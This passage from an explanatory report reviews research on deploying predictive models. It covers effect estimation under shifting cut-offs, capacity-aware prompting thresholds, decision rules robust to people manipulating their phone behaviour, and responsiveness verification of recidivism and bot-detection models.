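The result is an estimate of E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R = r], the average effect for patients with risk score r. The evidence comes entirely from simulations of programmes to prevent heart disease. The table shows one run of each scenario, with the effect measured at the final cut-off after 3,000 patients.

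| What changed during the study | Outcome | Estimated size of effect (95% interval) | True size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, to refer 30% of patients | Attending a preventive visit | 24.0 points (19.3 to 28.8) | 24.7 |
| Cut-off, to prioritise a new drug | Fall in cholesterol | 2.04 mg/dL (1.01 to 3.06) | 1.74 |
| Cut-off, to reach a target benefit | Fall in cholesterol | 2.95 mg/dL (2.01 to 3.90) | 2.70 |
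| Model, recalibrated on new results | Cardiovascular event | 13.2 points (3.9 to 22.5) | 9.0 |
| Model, revised to omit race and gender | Cardiovascular event | 12.8 points (3.4 to 22.1) | 9.0 |

Every interval included the true value, but in the last two runs the estimate was more than 40 per cent too high. Over 2,000 repetitions of each scenario, the method had consistently lower bias and mean squared error than four alternatives, including a plain comparison of treated and untreated patients.

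The method corrects for changes in the model but not for changes in people. It assumes that patients, from first to last, come from the same population and that treatment works equally well throughout. Habituation or a new epidemic would break that assumption. The method also requires that patients and staff cannot push a score across the cut-off, as New York's teachers did with exam papers. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues advise waiting before the first update and making later updates small and infrequent. They also advise expecting to need more patients than a randomised trial would, because only those near the cut-off contribute much to each estimate.

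### Capacity and imperfect compliance

Even an accurate model can direct help badly if its cut-off ignores how many places are available and who asks for them. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses services in which a prompt makes people more likely to request help, but some people request it without one. When requests exceed places, the service chooses among the requests at random.

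In the paper's main example, each of 100 people has a 10 per cent chance of requesting help unprompted and a 60 per cent chance if prompted. Their probabilities of needing help are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model ranks them perfectly by this probability. The table, calculated from these figures, shows how many of the people who need help would get it, on average.

| Who gets a prompt | Requests | With 10 places | With 20 places | With 40 places |
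|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| Top 60% | 40 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
| Everyone | 60 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

With 40 places, prompting only the top 40 per cent leaves 10 places empty. With 10 places, unprompted requests alone would fill the service, but prompting the top 30 per cent still raises the number of people in need who get help from 5.0 to 7.1, because more of the requests then come from people likely to need it. Chan and colleagues use the term "cannibalisation" for the opposite effect, in which less valuable requests take places from more valuable ones.

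They prove that the best cut-off is the lower of two:

- The capacity-matching cut-off produces just enough requests to fill the places. It prompts a share of people equal to (places per person − p) ÷ d, kept between 0 and 1, where p is the chance of an unprompted request and d is the increase from a prompt.
- The score-optimal cut-off gives the highest average need among people who make requests. Lowering the cut-off raises that average only while the next person to be prompted has a higher score than the current average. In the example, this stops at a score of 0.71, so the service prompts the top 29 per cent.

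The best share to prompt is therefore 29 per cent with 10 or 20 places and 60 per cent with 40. This share also depends on how people respond. If they tired of the prompts and the chance that a prompted person makes a request fell from 60 to 30 per cent, the best share with 20 places would rise to 50 per cent. Sending more prompts might then tire people faster, an effect the formula leaves out.

Chan and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation based on records of 85,160 hospital stays in New York. A physician assistant could check between 10 and 100 of 200 patients in a shift for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. With fixed cut-offs that flagged the top 20 or 40 per cent of patients, the assistant missed up to 40 per cent of the sepsis cases that they could have reached in time with the best cut-off.

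The usual measure of accuracy, the AUC, also favoured the wrong model when capacity was low. The AUC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, a model with an AUC of 0.806 reached up to 22.8 per cent more cases than one with 0.826. The model with the lower AUC was better over the range of cut-offs that the hospital would use.

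These results address proxy error, since accuracy is a poor measure of how many people a service helps. The method is easy to adopt because an institution can move a cut-off without retraining its model, but it needs good estimates of how people respond. The sepsis study based its response rates on a clinician's advice and did not measure them. Its results also depend on staff choosing randomly among requests, because prompting everyone can be best if staff always serve the people with the highest scores first. The simulation counted patients reached, which measures need and not the effect of treatment.

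### Decision rules that anticipate manipulation

When people change their behaviour to get a better result from a decision rule, retraining corrects for the change only after the rule has made mistakes. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, try to predict such changes beforehand.

Suppose a rule pays somebody β cents for each unit of a behaviour, such as a phone call, and changing the behaviour by z units costs the person ½cz². The person then does β ÷ c units more than usual. The standard approach chooses a rule that fits people's usual behaviour, x. The "strategy-robust" approach chooses α and β to minimise the average of

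[y − α − β(x + β ÷ c)]²

where y is the quantity the rule is meant to predict. If everybody shifted by the same amount, changing the constant α would be enough. The difficulty is that some people find it easier to shift than others, so a high value of x may reflect skill at manipulation instead of a high y. The method usually gives less weight to such behaviours, but it can give more weight if the people who find them easy to change are the ones the rule is looking for.

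The researchers tested this in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners and the app that imitated digital lending. The experiment had three stages:

1. In control weeks, the app recorded how people normally used their phones and paid them whatever they did.
2. In other weeks, it paid randomly chosen people for particular behaviours, such as each incoming call. These payments showed how costly each behaviour was to change.
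3. Finally, it offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whom it classified as having, for instance, a high income. Chance determined whether a person faced a standard or a strategy-robust rule, and whether the app disclosed the formula.

Texts were much easier to manipulate than calls. A reward of half a cent per action was estimated to produce about 14 extra outgoing texts a week but only one extra outgoing call. To predict income, the standard rule used outgoing calls, outgoing texts and incoming texts. The strategy-robust rule gave outgoing texts about a quarter of the weight that the standard rule did, and used evening texts instead of incoming ones.

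The table shows the typical gap between the income payment the app made and the one it should have made given the person's actual income.

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.549 | $3.675 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.525 | $3.484 |

When the formula was disclosed, the strategy-robust rule reduced the error by 5 per cent. The reduction was 4 per cent when the researchers combined income with an intelligence test, and 12 per cent across all the characteristics they tried. When the formula was secret, the reduction was about 1 per cent or less.

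The direction of these results fits the theory, but the comparison of income predictions after disclosure uses only 90 person-weeks under the standard rule and 74 under the strategy-robust rule. With samples that small, the estimated errors could easily differ by 5 per cent through chance. Phone use also explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, so neither rule could predict it very accurately. The larger benefit may be that an institution can publish a strategy-robust rule while losing less performance. Across all characteristics, disclosure worsened the standard rule's performance by 17 per cent and the strategy-robust rule's by 6 per cent.

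This method requires an experiment, which here took about 16 weeks, and its estimates go out of date if a behaviour becomes easier to fake. Asking experts would be cheaper. Predictions from 171 people had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs, and in simulation they substantially improved the rule for one of two outcomes. Simple retraining was less dependable: in simulations based on the Kenyan data, it came close to matching the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

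### Responsiveness verification

Developers can also test a finished model for reactions it might provoke. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how easily a model's prediction about a person could change. This can reveal two faults, predictions that change when people manipulate trivial details and predictions that stay the same whatever people do.

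The developer first writes an "interaction model", a list of the ways in which a person's recorded characteristics could change. For example, age can't go down, and somebody with no previous arrests can't have a previous conviction. A computer then draws many possible changes at random and checks what the model would predict after each. Responsiveness is the share that lead to a chosen result:

ρ(x) = probability that f(x′) is in the target set

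Here x′ is the person's altered record and f is the model. The developer needs to sample at least 299 changes, and find that none alters the prediction, to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 changes would alter it.

Cheon and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts whether people released from prison will be arrested again, using the records of 29,400 people from New York State. Among those it predicted would be rearrested, 17.3 per cent had a prediction that effectively could not change, even if their criminal history were cleared, which an ordinary accuracy test would not show. The model relied heavily on age at release and drug abuse.

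In another case, they looked for a model that could detect automated Twitter accounts and would be hard to fool. The table compares four ways of choosing this model.

| Check before deployment | Gameable predictions reported | Gameable under the full interaction model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 60.0% | 0.763 |
| Use only features that accounts can't change | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.570 |
| Test with a simplified interaction model | 0.0% | 57.1% | 0.754 |
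| Test with the full interaction model | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.727 |

The simplified test gave a perfect safety score to a model that was nearly as easy to game as the unchecked one. Testing with the full interaction model identified a much safer model that was only slightly less accurate.

However, even the full interaction model is a set of assumptions about what accounts can do, and no real operators tried to evade detection. Cheon and colleagues recommend repeating the test under several plausible interaction models. By default, the method also treats all feasible changes as equally likely, so a responsiveness of 10 per cent doesn't mean that 10 per cent of people will change their prediction. The test is easy to run because it only requires querying the model, and it can expose a weakness before that weakness harms anyone. It doesn't show whether people will exploit the weakness, or whether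 the new prediction would be right after they changed.

### Errors that remain

None of these methods corrects a goal that leaves something out. If a college counts only filed forms, it can use a control group to measure accurately how many extra forms its texts produce, but it will not learn whether the texts also make students anxious or lead advisers to neglect other problems. A better cut-off would increase the number of forms further. The college could detect the anxiety by surveying both groups, but it would first have to think of anxiety as a possible harm.

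Randomisation within a college also understates the effect of the texts if students who receive them remind friends in the control group. A control group cannot give advance warning of a change in responses, because it shows how students responded last spring, and the next texts go out before anyone knows whether students will respond the same way. A control group that lasts one year also cannot show an effect on graduation three years later.
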